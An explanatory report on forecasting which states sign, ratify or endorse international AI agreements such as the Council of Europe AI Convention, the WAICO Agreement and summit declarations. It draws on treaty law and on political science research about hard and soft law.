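# Forecasting Which States Join Binding and Non-Binding AI Agreements, and Why

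## What it means for a state to join an AI agreement

Since 2023, governments have concluded a series of international agreements on artificial intelligence. Two of the most prominent are treaties. One is the AI Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union. The other is the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Most of the rest are declarations from summits and conferences, which create political expectations but no legal duties.

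A forecast of who will join an AI agreement gives the probability that a particular state will take a particular step by a particular date. "Join" can refer to any of several steps, which differ greatly in the burden they place on a government and in what they commit it to. Most of the terms for distinguishing these steps come from treaty law, and some come from political science.

### What makes an agreement binding

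The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how states make and end treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document's title therefore doesn't determine whether it is binding. That depends on whether the parties intended to take on obligations under international law. A memorandum or an exchange of letters can bind states just as a convention or protocol can, and a document with a solemn name may create no legal duty.

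Courts look for an intention to be bound in the text and its circumstances, and give little weight to what officials later say they meant. In 1994 the International Court of Justice considered whether minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement. Bahrain's minister maintained that he had never meant to conclude one. The Court found that the minutes listed commitments to which both governments had consented, and held that they were binding.

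The quickest way to tell whether an AI agreement is binding is to read its final clauses. The AI Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) ends with clauses on signature, ratification, entry into force and denunciation, and its main articles set out what each party "shall" do. Summit declarations have no such clauses and use softer verbs, such as "affirm", "resolve" or "encourage". According to the AI Convention's preamble, the word "framework" in its full title means that later instruments may supplement it on specific issues. The word does not make the convention less binding.

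### From an agreed text to a legal duty

A treaty begins with adoption, which fixes its wording but does not bind any state. The Council of Europe started preparatory work on its AI treaty in 2019, and a drafting committee took over in 2022. The Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, adopted the final text in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024.

The next step is for the state to sign. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and under Article 30 only the organisation's member states, the non-member states that helped to draft the text, and the European Union may sign it. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign any treaty because of their office, but anyone else generally needs a document called full powers. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the WAICO Agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the *Signing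 Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Two weeks later the ambassadors of Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed for their governments, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Some treaties bind a state as soon as it signs, but the AI Convention also requires ratification, acceptance or approval (Article 30). These three acts have the same effect in international law, and a state uses whichever suits its own constitutional practice.

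Before it can ratify, a government usually needs domestic approval. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must consent. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress voted to ratify the WAICO Agreement on 6 November 2026, according to *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. That was 113 days after China signed. The European Union took longer over the AI Convention. It signed on the opening day, and the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2025 that the EU's member governments conclude the treaty (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing.

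News reports often blur two meanings of "ratification." In domestic politics it is the vote in parliament, while in international law it is the act by which a state tells the other parties that it consents to be bound. That consent normally takes effect when states exchange their instruments of ratification, deposit them with the treaty's custodian (the depositary), or notify the other parties (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 16, as reproduced by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization).

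The Chinese vote shows why the difference matters. The one-sentence decision, which appears in full in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), approves the agreement that China signed on 16 July and contains nothing about a deposit. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described China as the first state to ratify, according to Cao and Sun's Xinhua report, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). He was right in the domestic sense, but that does not establish when China became committed towards the other signatories.

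A state that ratifies a treaty is not bound by its terms until the treaty enters into force. The AI Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. If it met the requirement on 10 March 2027, for example, it would enter into force on 1 July. By October 2026, the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's treaty database listed one ratification, by the EU. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

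Five ratifications is a low threshold. The UN treaty on the high seas needed 60, according to *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* from Azerbaijan's state news agency, AZERTAC, which also reported that the UN cybercrime treaty needs 40. A low threshold lets a treaty enter into force with few members, so forecasting that the convention will enter into force is very different from forecasting that most eligible states will ratify it.

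A state that did not sign may be able to join later by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as signature and ratification together. Under the AI Convention, the Committee of Ministers may invite a state that took no part in the drafting only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees. Brazil or Kenya, for instance, could not join today even if its government wanted to. WAICO's founders, by contrast, present their organisation as open to any state.

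Writers also use "accede" loosely. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from a European standardisation project in China, describes the eight states whose representatives signed on 30 and 31 July as "acceding" to WAICO shortly after the ceremony. China's foreign ministry calls the signatories "founding members", which does not indicate which of them have finished their domestic procedures.

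### Reservations, declarations and withdrawal

A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes the legal effect of part of a treaty for itself. Negotiators can forbid reservations, and the AI Convention allows only one, which lets federal states limit their obligations to fit the division of powers between the central government and its constituent states or provinces.

Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, which include most AI companies, Article 3 lets a party choose between applying the convention's principles and obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures", and the party must declare its choice. The Dutch register lists the declarations made so far. Norway chose direct application. Ukraine chose other measures, and separately excluded the territory under Russian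 occupation for as long as the occupation lasts. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act. Two signatories can therefore have made rather different commitments about the companies within their borders.

Leaving the AI Convention is formally easy. Any party may denounce it at any time by notifying the Council of Europe's Secretary General, and the denunciation takes effect after a three-month interval. A state that has only signed cannot denounce the convention, but it can declare that it will not ratify. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention governs the legal effect of that declaration.

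### What a signature alone requires

In *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, Kritsiotis counts seven places where the Vienna Convention refers to a treaty's object and purpose, and calls Article 18 perhaps the most celebrated. Under this article, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose "until it shall have made its intention clear not to become a party". A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided this is not unduly delayed.

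This is much less than a duty to comply. The textbook case is a state that signs a treaty promising to hand over an object and then destroys the object, which makes ratification pointless. A signatory that merely carries on as before does not normally do that.

The Article 18 duty is hard to pin down for the AI Convention, whose stated aim is that people should respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to retirement. A sufficiently repressive government programme could conceivably defeat that aim, but an ordinary failure to legislate would not. The duty would constrain signatories more under a treaty banning a class of weapon, because a signatory that began mass-producing the weapon would plainly be defeating the treaty's aim.

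A state that has signed a treaty can end its obligations under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention by making clear, in any form, that it does not intend to become a party. In May 2002 the United States wrote to the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to become a party to the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but its letter closely follows Article 18. Newspapers called this "unsigning", although the signature stayed on the record. A count of signatures can therefore include states that have said they do not intend to join.

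### Endorsing a declaration

None of these requirements applies to a non-binding agreement. The host government circulates a text, other governments agree to have their names on it, and a minister can approve this in a day without a parliamentary vote. The agreement needs no depositary or minimum number of supporters and has no date of entry into force. A government that dislikes a passage can publish its own statement or stay off the list, and one that later loses interest can stop mentioning the text.

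Other governments and campaigners can cite a non-binding declaration to criticize a state that endorsed it and then ignored it, and officials can use it at home to argue for a policy or a budget. But no state can claim that another broke the law by disregarding it.

Signing a treaty is closer in effort to endorsing a declaration than to ratifying the treaty. For example, representatives of 29 states signed the WAICO Agreement at a single ceremony. A forecaster who treats treaties as hard to join and declarations as easy will give signatures too much weight.

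### How law-like an agreement is

Whether an agreement binds is one question about it, and governments care about others. Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal proposed a standard way of describing them in "The Concept of Legalization" (2000). They rated agreements on three dimensions:

- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule legally binds those who accept it.
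- **Precision** is how clearly the rule defines the conduct that it requires, permits or forbids.
- **Delegation** is how far states have given third parties, such as courts or secretariats, authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can be high on one and low on another.

The Council of Europe's AI Convention is binding, but some of its obligations are vague. Article 8 obliges each party to "adopt or maintain measures" that ensure adequate transparency and oversight, tailored to specific contexts and risks. One government might respond with a licensing law and another with guidance to its ministries, and neither would clearly fall short of the article. Article 24 is more precise, requiring each party to report within two years of joining on what it has done, and anyone can check whether it has reported.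 Article 13 is weaker, and only calls upon the parties to act "as appropriate" on controlled environments for testing AI.

The Council of Europe's AI convention delegates little authority. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' own representatives, can recommend how to interpret it, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Council of Europe members delegate far more to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind them. This difference affects sovereignty costs, meaning the freedom a state gives up to decide for itself when it accepts rules or outside judges.

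According to SESEC's outline, WAICO has a Council that makes decisions, a Secretariat that carries them out, and the power to create subsidiary bodies. Its listed tasks are training, technology exchange and support for the UN, and none of them requires members to regulate AI at home in a particular way.

An agreement can also be precise without being binding. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement created no legal duty, but it sets one requirement for one decision, and a system that launched nuclear weapons without a human decision would contradict it. The phrase "human control" does leave room for argument about how much an AI system may advise or filter information. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024, AI developers made a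 more precise but still voluntary promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France.

Kal Raustiala, in "Form and Substance in International Agreements" (2005), rejected the idea of obligation as a sliding scale. He argued that states make a yes-or-no choice between a contract, which is legally binding, and a pledge, which is not. On that view, a vague treaty is still fully a treaty, and its vagueness is part of its substance. Forecasters can use both approaches, since an agreement's legal status determines which steps a state must take, while precision and delegation help show how burdensome those steps will be.

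### The main AI instruments

The treaty counts below date from October 2026 for the AI Convention and November 2026 for WAICO. Figures for the declarations are rounded or date from their launch, since governments can add their names later. REAIM is a series of intergovernmental summits on responsible AI in the military domain.

| Instrument | Year | Binding? | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | 2023 | No | More than 50 states by late 2024 |
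| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | No | 28 states and the EU at launch |
| Seoul Declaration | 2024 | No | 10 states and the EU at launch |
| AI Convention | 2024 | Yes, for those that ratify, once in force | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified; not in force |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action | 2024 | No | About 60 states at launch |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 2025 | No | About 60 at launch, including international bodies |
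| New Delhi declaration | 2026 | No | About 90 at launch, including international bodies |
| WAICO Agreement | 2026 | Yes, for those that complete the steps of joining | 38 founding members; China the first to approve ratification |

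## Fixing the question: what counts as joining, who could join, and which record decides

Joining can mean endorsing, signing or ratifying, so two people could reasonably disagree on the answer to a question such as "will countries back the AI treaty?" Twenty states have signed the AI Convention but only one has ratified it, so one person could say yes and the other no. The question also has no deadline, so it can never be settled as no. Since July 2026, "the AI treaty" could also refer to either of two treaties.

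Before estimating anything, a forecaster has to fix the outcome, the deadline, the states that could bring the outcome about, and the official record for judging whether the outcome occurred.

### Three questions in place of one

Suppose that a forecaster in December 2026 wants to know how the AI Convention will fare. The vague question can become three:

1. Will Australia sign the AI Convention by 31 December 2027?
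2. Will the United Kingdom deposit its ratification of the AI Convention by 31 December 2027?
3. Will the AI Convention enter into force by 31 December 2027?

The Council of Europe is the convention's depositary, so its list of signatures and ratifications decides all three. The date of the signature or ratification counts, even if it was posted later.

Australia helped to draft the convention and can sign it now. The United Kingdom signed it on the opening day and can ratify it. Whether Australia signs, whether the United Kingdom ratifies and whether the convention enters into force are only loosely connected questions. An Australian signature would not bring entry into force any closer, and the convention could enter into force without either country.

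The third question depends partly on arithmetic. According to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the AI Convention on 28 October 2026. With the EU, that makes two ratifications, so the convention needs three more, at least two of them from member states. The Council of Europe's November list, whose latest entry is from 9 November, has no further entries on the convention. Because of the three-month wait, the last ratification needed must arrive by the end of August 2027 for the question to resolve as yes. If it came in September, the convention would enter into force on 1 January 2028, and the question would resolve as no even though the convention already had enough ratifications. A forecaster more interested in when governments commit than in when their duties begin should ask when the convention will reach its threshold.

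A question should say "deposit" or "notify" instead of "ratify", because "ratify" can refer to a domestic vote, as it did in the reports on China and WAICO.

The probability that a state joins depends heavily on the forecast's deadline. Bosnia and Herzegovina signed the AI Convention on 9 December 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2025), and ratified it less than eleven months later, while the EU took twenty months. A forecaster could sensibly give a signatory a 3% chance of ratifying within six months and a 40% chance of ratifying within three years.

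### Which record decides

For a treaty, the best record is the depositary's, because states send their ratifications there. Copies are convenient but lag behind it. According to its change log, the Dutch Treaty Database added the EU's ratification of 15 May 2026 on 3 June, and Bosnia and Herzegovina's signature of 9 December 2025 on 9 January 2026. Its copy of 23 October 2026, which listed only the EU's ratification, was out of date within a week. Anyone who resolves a question from such a copy should wait a month or two after the deadline.

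News sites and company blogs can be wrong by much more than a few weeks. Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024), an article for the AI auditing company BABL AI, carries an update from August 2025. According to the update, the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, and the ratifying states included the United Kingdom, France and Norway. In fact, the United Kingdom and Norway had signed but not ratified, and France had done neither.

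A reader could have caught the error by applying the convention's entry-into-force rule, which Werner's article also gives. To enter into force on 1 November 2025, the convention would have had to reach its ratification threshold in July 2025, but no party ratified until May 2026. A month after the false update, on the first anniversary of the convention's opening for signature, Wahl reported in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that 16 countries and the EU had signed and that the convention still needed five ratifications.

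Other web pages made similar mistakes. *Global Artificial Intelligence Treaty Ratification* said the threshold was crossed in early 2026, when there were still no ratifications. AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It* claimed the convention had more than 50 "endorsing parties" at about the same time, when it had fewer than 20 signatories. That figure may come from the 57 states that took part in negotiating the text. Finding the same claim on several such pages adds little confidence because writers copy from one another, and a single dated entry from the depositary outweighs all of them.

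Even an official page can mislead someone who counts quickly. The Council of Europe's information page on the convention has listed the EU twice, under "Parties" and among the signatories. One version listed 20 signatories but omitted Albania, which signed in June 2026. Adding the one party to those 20 gives the correct total of 21, but only because the second EU entry makes up for the missing Albania.

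Declarations have no depositary. The nearest equivalent is the host government's list of endorsers, which the host can change at any time without notice. A question about a declaration should name that list and a date for checking it, and a careful forecaster saves a copy.

### Counting the New Delhi endorsements

The number of endorsers of the declaration from the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, depends on the date of the count and whether it includes international organisations. On 21 February the Indian state broadcaster reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it (News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026)). Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) had "88 countries" in its headline, but the article quoted India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying 86 countries and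 two international organisations. Days later the ministry announced that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations (IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026)).

The names of the endorsers explain all but one of the figures. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Without Bangladesh, it has 86 countries and two organisations, which is the minister's figure. Adding Costa Rica and Guatemala to the full list makes 89 countries and two organisations, or 91 endorsers. The "89 countries and the EU" in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’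 endorsed at global summit* (2026) matches this longest list without the UN agency. The unexplained figure is in the headline of The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), though the article itself gives 88.

A question asking whether at least 88 countries would endorse the declaration would therefore have resolved as no on 21 February and as yes about a week later. Someone who read only the Deccan Chronicle headline would have resolved it as yes immediately. Late endorsements are common enough that the question has to specify either the close of the summit or a later date. The declaration can't be used to resolve the question because its final text doesn't give the number of countries, although a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February (Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)) had a blank for it.

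The EU causes a different problem. It and its 27 member states account for 28 of the 91 names on the New Delhi list, but the bloc accounts for only one of the 21 on the AI Convention's. Without the EU, its members and the UN agency, the declaration has 62 states to the convention's 20, or about three to one, while the full lists give a ratio of more than four to one. The members' endorsements were also not separate decisions, since EU governments discuss such texts together, and the circulated draft went to a working party of their officials.

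Reports also confuse adoption with endorsement. When a conference adopts a text without a vote, this shows only that nobody present objected strongly enough to stop it. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI this way in March 2024, with more than 120 states as co-sponsors. The list of co-sponsors is a better measure of support than the full membership of 193, because each co-sponsor had to act to get its name on the text.

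### Who could have joined

The rate at which states join an agreement depends on which states are counted as able to join. The Pioneer reported that about 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit. If all 89 countries that eventually endorsed the declaration were among them, about 75% of participants endorsed it. Dividing 89 by the 193 members of the United Nations gives 46%. The 75% rate is the more useful starting point for a state that is sure to attend the next summit, but it is much too high for a state picked at random.

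Attendance depends heavily on the host. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written before the Paris summit, sets out four ways to choose participants: the host decides the invitations, the participants agree on criteria for membership, a core group meets with guests the host chooses, or the summit is open to every country. The memo recommends a core group for governing the most advanced AI, suggesting 15 states and the EU as members, and a wider track for other subjects. Twelve endorsements would be a success for a summit of that group but a failure for one the size of New Delhi's.

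Hosts can invite governments that are likely to agree. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley Park in 2023, and every government represented there backed the declaration. That 100% rate reflects the guest list as much as the appeal of the text. Governments also select themselves, because they often see a draft beforehand and can send a junior official or nobody if they dislike it. The rate among states that attended therefore probably overstates how willing the others would have been.

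A forecaster can estimate separately whether a state will attend a summit and whether it will endorse if it attends. If a state has a 60% chance of attending the next summit, and attending states endorse 75% of the time, its chance of endorsing is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. The chance that it stays away but endorses later would add a little. Separate estimates also show where the uncertainty lies, which for a small state with no official responsible for AI may be mostly in whether it attends.

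A government's name can therefore be missing because it refused, because the host did not invite it, or because nobody in the ministry had time to clear the text. With treaties, a state can also be missing because the law does not allow it to join. When the AI Convention opened, Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark global AI treaty* called many major Asian and Middle Eastern countries, and Russia, "notably absent", but most of them had no right to sign. Russia, for example, had lost its membership of the Council of Europe in 2022 and took no part in the final negotiations.

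It is less clear whether EU members should count as states that could join. The convention allows them to sign as members of the Council of Europe. But the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) holds that the convention falls under the EU's exclusive powers, so only the EU should become a party. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* nevertheless described individual member states as parties alongside the EU. Leaving out EU members raises the signing rate from 33% (15 of the Council of Europe's 46 members) to 79% (15 of the remaining 19).

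That denominator could change. The EU wants 27 votes in the convention's Conference of the Parties, whose members must agree on its rules within a year of entry into force. If the EU does not get them, the Council of the European Union wants the Commission to propose that the member states join as well. A forecast to 2029 should allow for 27 more states becoming eligible together and probably joining at about the same time.

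### A coding scheme

To compare instruments, a forecaster needs to record more than a yes or a no for each state. Six codes cover most cases:

| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Refused | The state could have joined, and there is evidence that its government chose not to |
| Absent | The state's name is missing, and there is no good evidence why |
| Not eligible | The host did not invite the state, or the treaty gave it no way to join |
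| Endorsed | The state is on the host's list of supporters |
| Signed | The depositary lists a signature but no ratification |
| Ratified | The depositary lists a ratification, acceptance, approval or accession |

Every code needs a date and a source. "Absent" means missing from the list, so it can apply to a state whose delegation attended. If a signatory formally announces that it will not ratify, as the United States did with the Rome Statute in 2002, its code changes from "signed" to "refused" on the day of the announcement.

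The next table applies the codes to five states at the New Delhi summit. States cannot sign or ratify a declaration, so the last column gives their positions on the AI Convention.

| State | New Delhi, 21 February 2026 | New Delhi, March 2026 | AI Convention, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Signed |
| Germany | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not eligible (the EU is the party) |
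| Kenya | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not eligible until entry into force |
| Costa Rica | Absent | Endorsed | Absent |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Absent | Absent | Ratified |

A state's absence from an agreement does not necessarily mean it refused to join. Bosnia and Herzegovina was missing from a declaration that required almost nothing of its endorsers, but eight months later it became the first state to ratify the AI convention. Costa Rica's absence in February lasted only a few days. Its absence from the convention is more informative, because it took part in the drafting and has been free to sign since September 2024. Kenya's position on the convention is no evidence of what its government wants.

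None of the five counts as "refused" at New Delhi, but the United States does at the previous summit, in Paris. Its vice-president attended and spoke, but the country did not join the statement, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) recalled. A two-value scheme would code both the United States in Paris and Bosnia and Herzegovina in New Delhi as zero.

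When calculating a rate, a forecaster should leave out the states coded "not eligible" and count refusals as noes. The absent states require judgement. If a state's delegation attended, its government had the text and a chance to endorse it, so counting the state as a no is reasonable. If nobody knows whether the host invited the state, it is safer to calculate the rate with and without it and treat the gap as part of the uncertainty.

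## Why states accept or avoid binding commitments

Governments rarely give all their reasons for joining an agreement or staying out of it, so forecasters use explanations from research on older treaties. The best evidence on joining comes from other fields, especially the environment, because most work on international AI rules was still descriptive or policy-oriented when Tallberg, Erman and colleagues reviewed it in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The main explanations concern an agreement's legal form, how much change it requires, which other states are joining, and whether a government has the staff and money to take part. These explanations can predict quite different members for the same agreement.

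### The price of a binding promise

A promise is worth more to the other side when breaking it would hurt whoever made it. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000) builds on this idea to explain why governments sometimes choose binding treaties with precise rules and strong outside bodies ("hard law") and sometimes prefer looser arrangements ("soft law"). Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) covers both this argument and those of its critics.

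A state that breaks a treaty may face legal sanctions, and it damages its reputation for keeping its word. Where parliament has written the treaty into domestic law, courts and campaigners at home can also hold the government to it. A court or treaty body can settle what an unclear clause means, so the parties don't have to renegotiate whenever something unforeseen happens.

The same features create sovereignty costs, because they take decisions away from the government. Governments also bargain harder and longer over a binding text, and have more difficulty changing it later. Abbott and Snidal therefore expect states to choose hard law where cooperation would bring large gains and cheating would be tempting and damaging. They expect softer agreements where there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, the subject is politically sensitive or domestic approval is difficult. They think a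 soft agreement is sometimes a step toward a treaty, but often the better choice in itself.

On this account, governments will favor a binding text if they worry more about other states cheating than about being supervised by outsiders. The two worries often go together. A country with large AI companies, for example, stands to gain a lot by binding its rivals but also to lose a lot if it is bound too. The theory gives no way to tell which worry will prevail, so a forecaster has to estimate both.

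Charles Lipson explained why governments choose informal agreements in "Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?" (1991). An informal agreement lets a government avoid a formal, visible pledge and the obstacles to ratification, act quickly and quietly, and revise or drop the arrangement later. Lipson argued that states also use informal agreements for important matters, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to end the Cuban missile crisis. His account suggests that declarations suit governments that face a hostile legislature, are in a hurry or expect to change course.

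States also avoid binding commitments when they doubt their own future compliance. Guzman (2003) pointed out that choosing a treaty, accepting compulsory dispute resolution and setting up monitoring all make a violation more damaging to the violator. These choices help a state that is sure it will comply but are risky for one that may not manage to. Shaffer and Pollack report that Guzman later concluded that uncertain states choose soft law to limit the damage to their reputations if they breach an agreement. AI could produce a lot of this caution, because a government that signs in 2026 can't know what systems its companies or armed forces will be running in 2030. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) proposed an international framework whose rules could be binding or non-binding, depending on what the parties preferred.

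Binding agreements aren't always more demanding than non-binding ones, though all these arguments treat them that way. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separated an agreement's legal status from its substance (the policy changes it requires) and its structure (its arrangements for monitoring and for handling violations). The 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital has no legal force, yet more than 100 countries changed their banking rules to follow it. The US Senate and the Russian parliament both approved the binding 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads, but it had no verification system of its own, and its limit took effect only on the day the treaty was due to expire.

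Someone who knows only that a text is binding therefore knows little about how much it will burden a particular government. The burden also varies among states in the same agreement. Raustiala expects powerful states to shape the text to fit what they already do, which leaves the larger changes to weaker states. Governments that would have to change the most are the least likely to join.

### Depth and participation

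"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, is the best-known account of how an agreement's substance affects which states join. It argues that other scholars' finding that states obey most treaties most of the time doesn't prove that states cooperate much, because many treaties require little beyond what their members would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom judged an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. One of their examples was the Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution agreement. Its negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful limit on dumping and any means of enforcement, and pollution then increased.

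Shallow agreements, which require little of their members, may attract more states than deep ones. Political scientists call this the "depth versus participation" dilemma. A long list of members may therefore be a sign that an agreement requires almost nothing.

How much a treaty requires a state to change depends on the state as well as the text. The EU has said that it will apply the AI Convention to companies through its own AI Act, so joining requires less new law from the EU than from a country with no AI legislation. If this explanation is right, the first states to ratify will be those whose laws already match the treaty, and their ratifications will change little.

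*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) cites a formal model by Michael Gilligan (2004) in which the dilemma arises only if every member has to set its policy at the same level. If members can choose their own levels, a strict state and a relaxed one can both join. The AI Convention gives its parties some of this freedom in how they deal with private companies.

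They themselves object that depth has several parts, which may affect governments differently. They expected specific targets, monitoring and enforcement to put governments off, but dispute settlement, a secretariat, and financial or technical help to attract them.

### Two tests on environmental treaties

Bernauer and colleagues coded the texts of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country, and counted how many states had ratified each by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180. Their statistical model estimates how this count changes with each treaty feature while the others stay fixed, and it adjusts for older treaties having had more time to collect ratifications. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from their published standard errors.

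| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |
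| Deals with a global public good | −45% | −60% to −25% |

Specific targets reduced participation, although the true reduction could be anywhere from slight to nearly half. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no detectable effect, but the estimates are uncertain enough to allow for a drop of a fifth. The researchers could not rule out that such provisions in environmental treaties are too weak to worry any government. Dispute settlement provisions increased participation most clearly when the treaty sent disputes to an outside body such as the International Court of Justice. The result for secretariats went against the researchers' expectations, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded protocols and analyzed only the 143 stand-alone treaties.

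Treaties offering assistance to developing countries had more than seven times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties without it, by far the largest estimate.

The model's predictions for particular treaties show how much treaty design leaves unexplained. It predicts 56 ratifications for the Convention on the High Seas, which had 59. But its predictions are off by a factor of about two for the main convention on pollution from ships (56 predicted, 26 actual) and the convention on migratory species (28 predicted, 59 actual).

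It predicts 118 ratifications for the UN climate convention and only 64 for the Kyoto Protocol, which added emission targets. The targets lower Kyoto's predicted figure by 30%, but its use of an existing secretariat offsets most of that. Most of the remaining gap arises because Kyoto had been open for about eight years and the convention for fourteen. A forecaster comparing treaties needs to correct for how long each has been open before attributing any difference to their terms.

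Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, used much of the same material but followed individual states. They recorded whether each of about 160 countries ratified each of 220 environmental treaties in every year from 1950 to 2000, dropping a country from a treaty's data once it had ratified. This gave 538,036 observations. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: specific targets, monitoring and enforcement, and dispute settlement.

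The odds of ratification in any given year were 24% lower for hard treaties than for soft ones. States ratified in under 1% of the yearly observations, so the effect builds up slowly. A state with a steady 1% chance each year of ratifying a soft treaty would have an 18% chance of ratifying it within 20 years, compared with 14% for a hard treaty.

Requiring domestic approval by a simple majority in the legislature had no detectable effect, but requiring a supermajority lowered the odds by about a third. A hard treaty that needed a supermajority had less than half the estimated chance of a soft treaty that needed a simple majority.

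Spilker and Koubi's result agrees only in part with the earlier one, though they regard it as supporting that result. Bernauer and colleagues found that specific targets discouraged ratification and dispute settlement encouraged it, but the "hard" label combines both in a single measure. The label also classifies some treaties oddly. The international whaling convention counts as soft, despite its specific targets, because it has none of the other features. Bernauer and colleagues have posted their data (*Dataset on Depth vs. Participation*, 2013), so forecasters can try other categories.

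Both samples contain only binding treaties, so neither study can show how many more states would have joined if the same text had been a declaration. The argument about legal form still rests on reasoning and individual cases.

The results may also apply better to some subjects than others. Spilker and Koubi expect theirs to apply to human rights treaties because, as with environmental treaties, states can't usefully retaliate against a violation by committing the same violation themselves. They expect a smaller effect in trade, where states can. But human rights and environmental treaties differ in design. In a random sample of agreements registered with the UN, Koremenos (2016, *The Continent of International Law*) found dispute provisions in under a third of the environmental agreements and about twice that share of the human rights agreements.

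### Alignment and imitation

Governments also look at who else is joining. Political scientists usually use votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how closely two states are aligned. They place states along a line so that those close together tend to vote the same way. A state's position on the line is called its ideal point.

The UN General Assembly votes on different resolutions each year, so earlier measures based on its votes could show a state changing its position when only the agenda had changed. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten addressed this in "Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data" (2017) by using resolutions that recur in nearly the same words as fixed points for comparing one year with another. Their scale runs roughly from states that support the US-led international order to states that oppose it.

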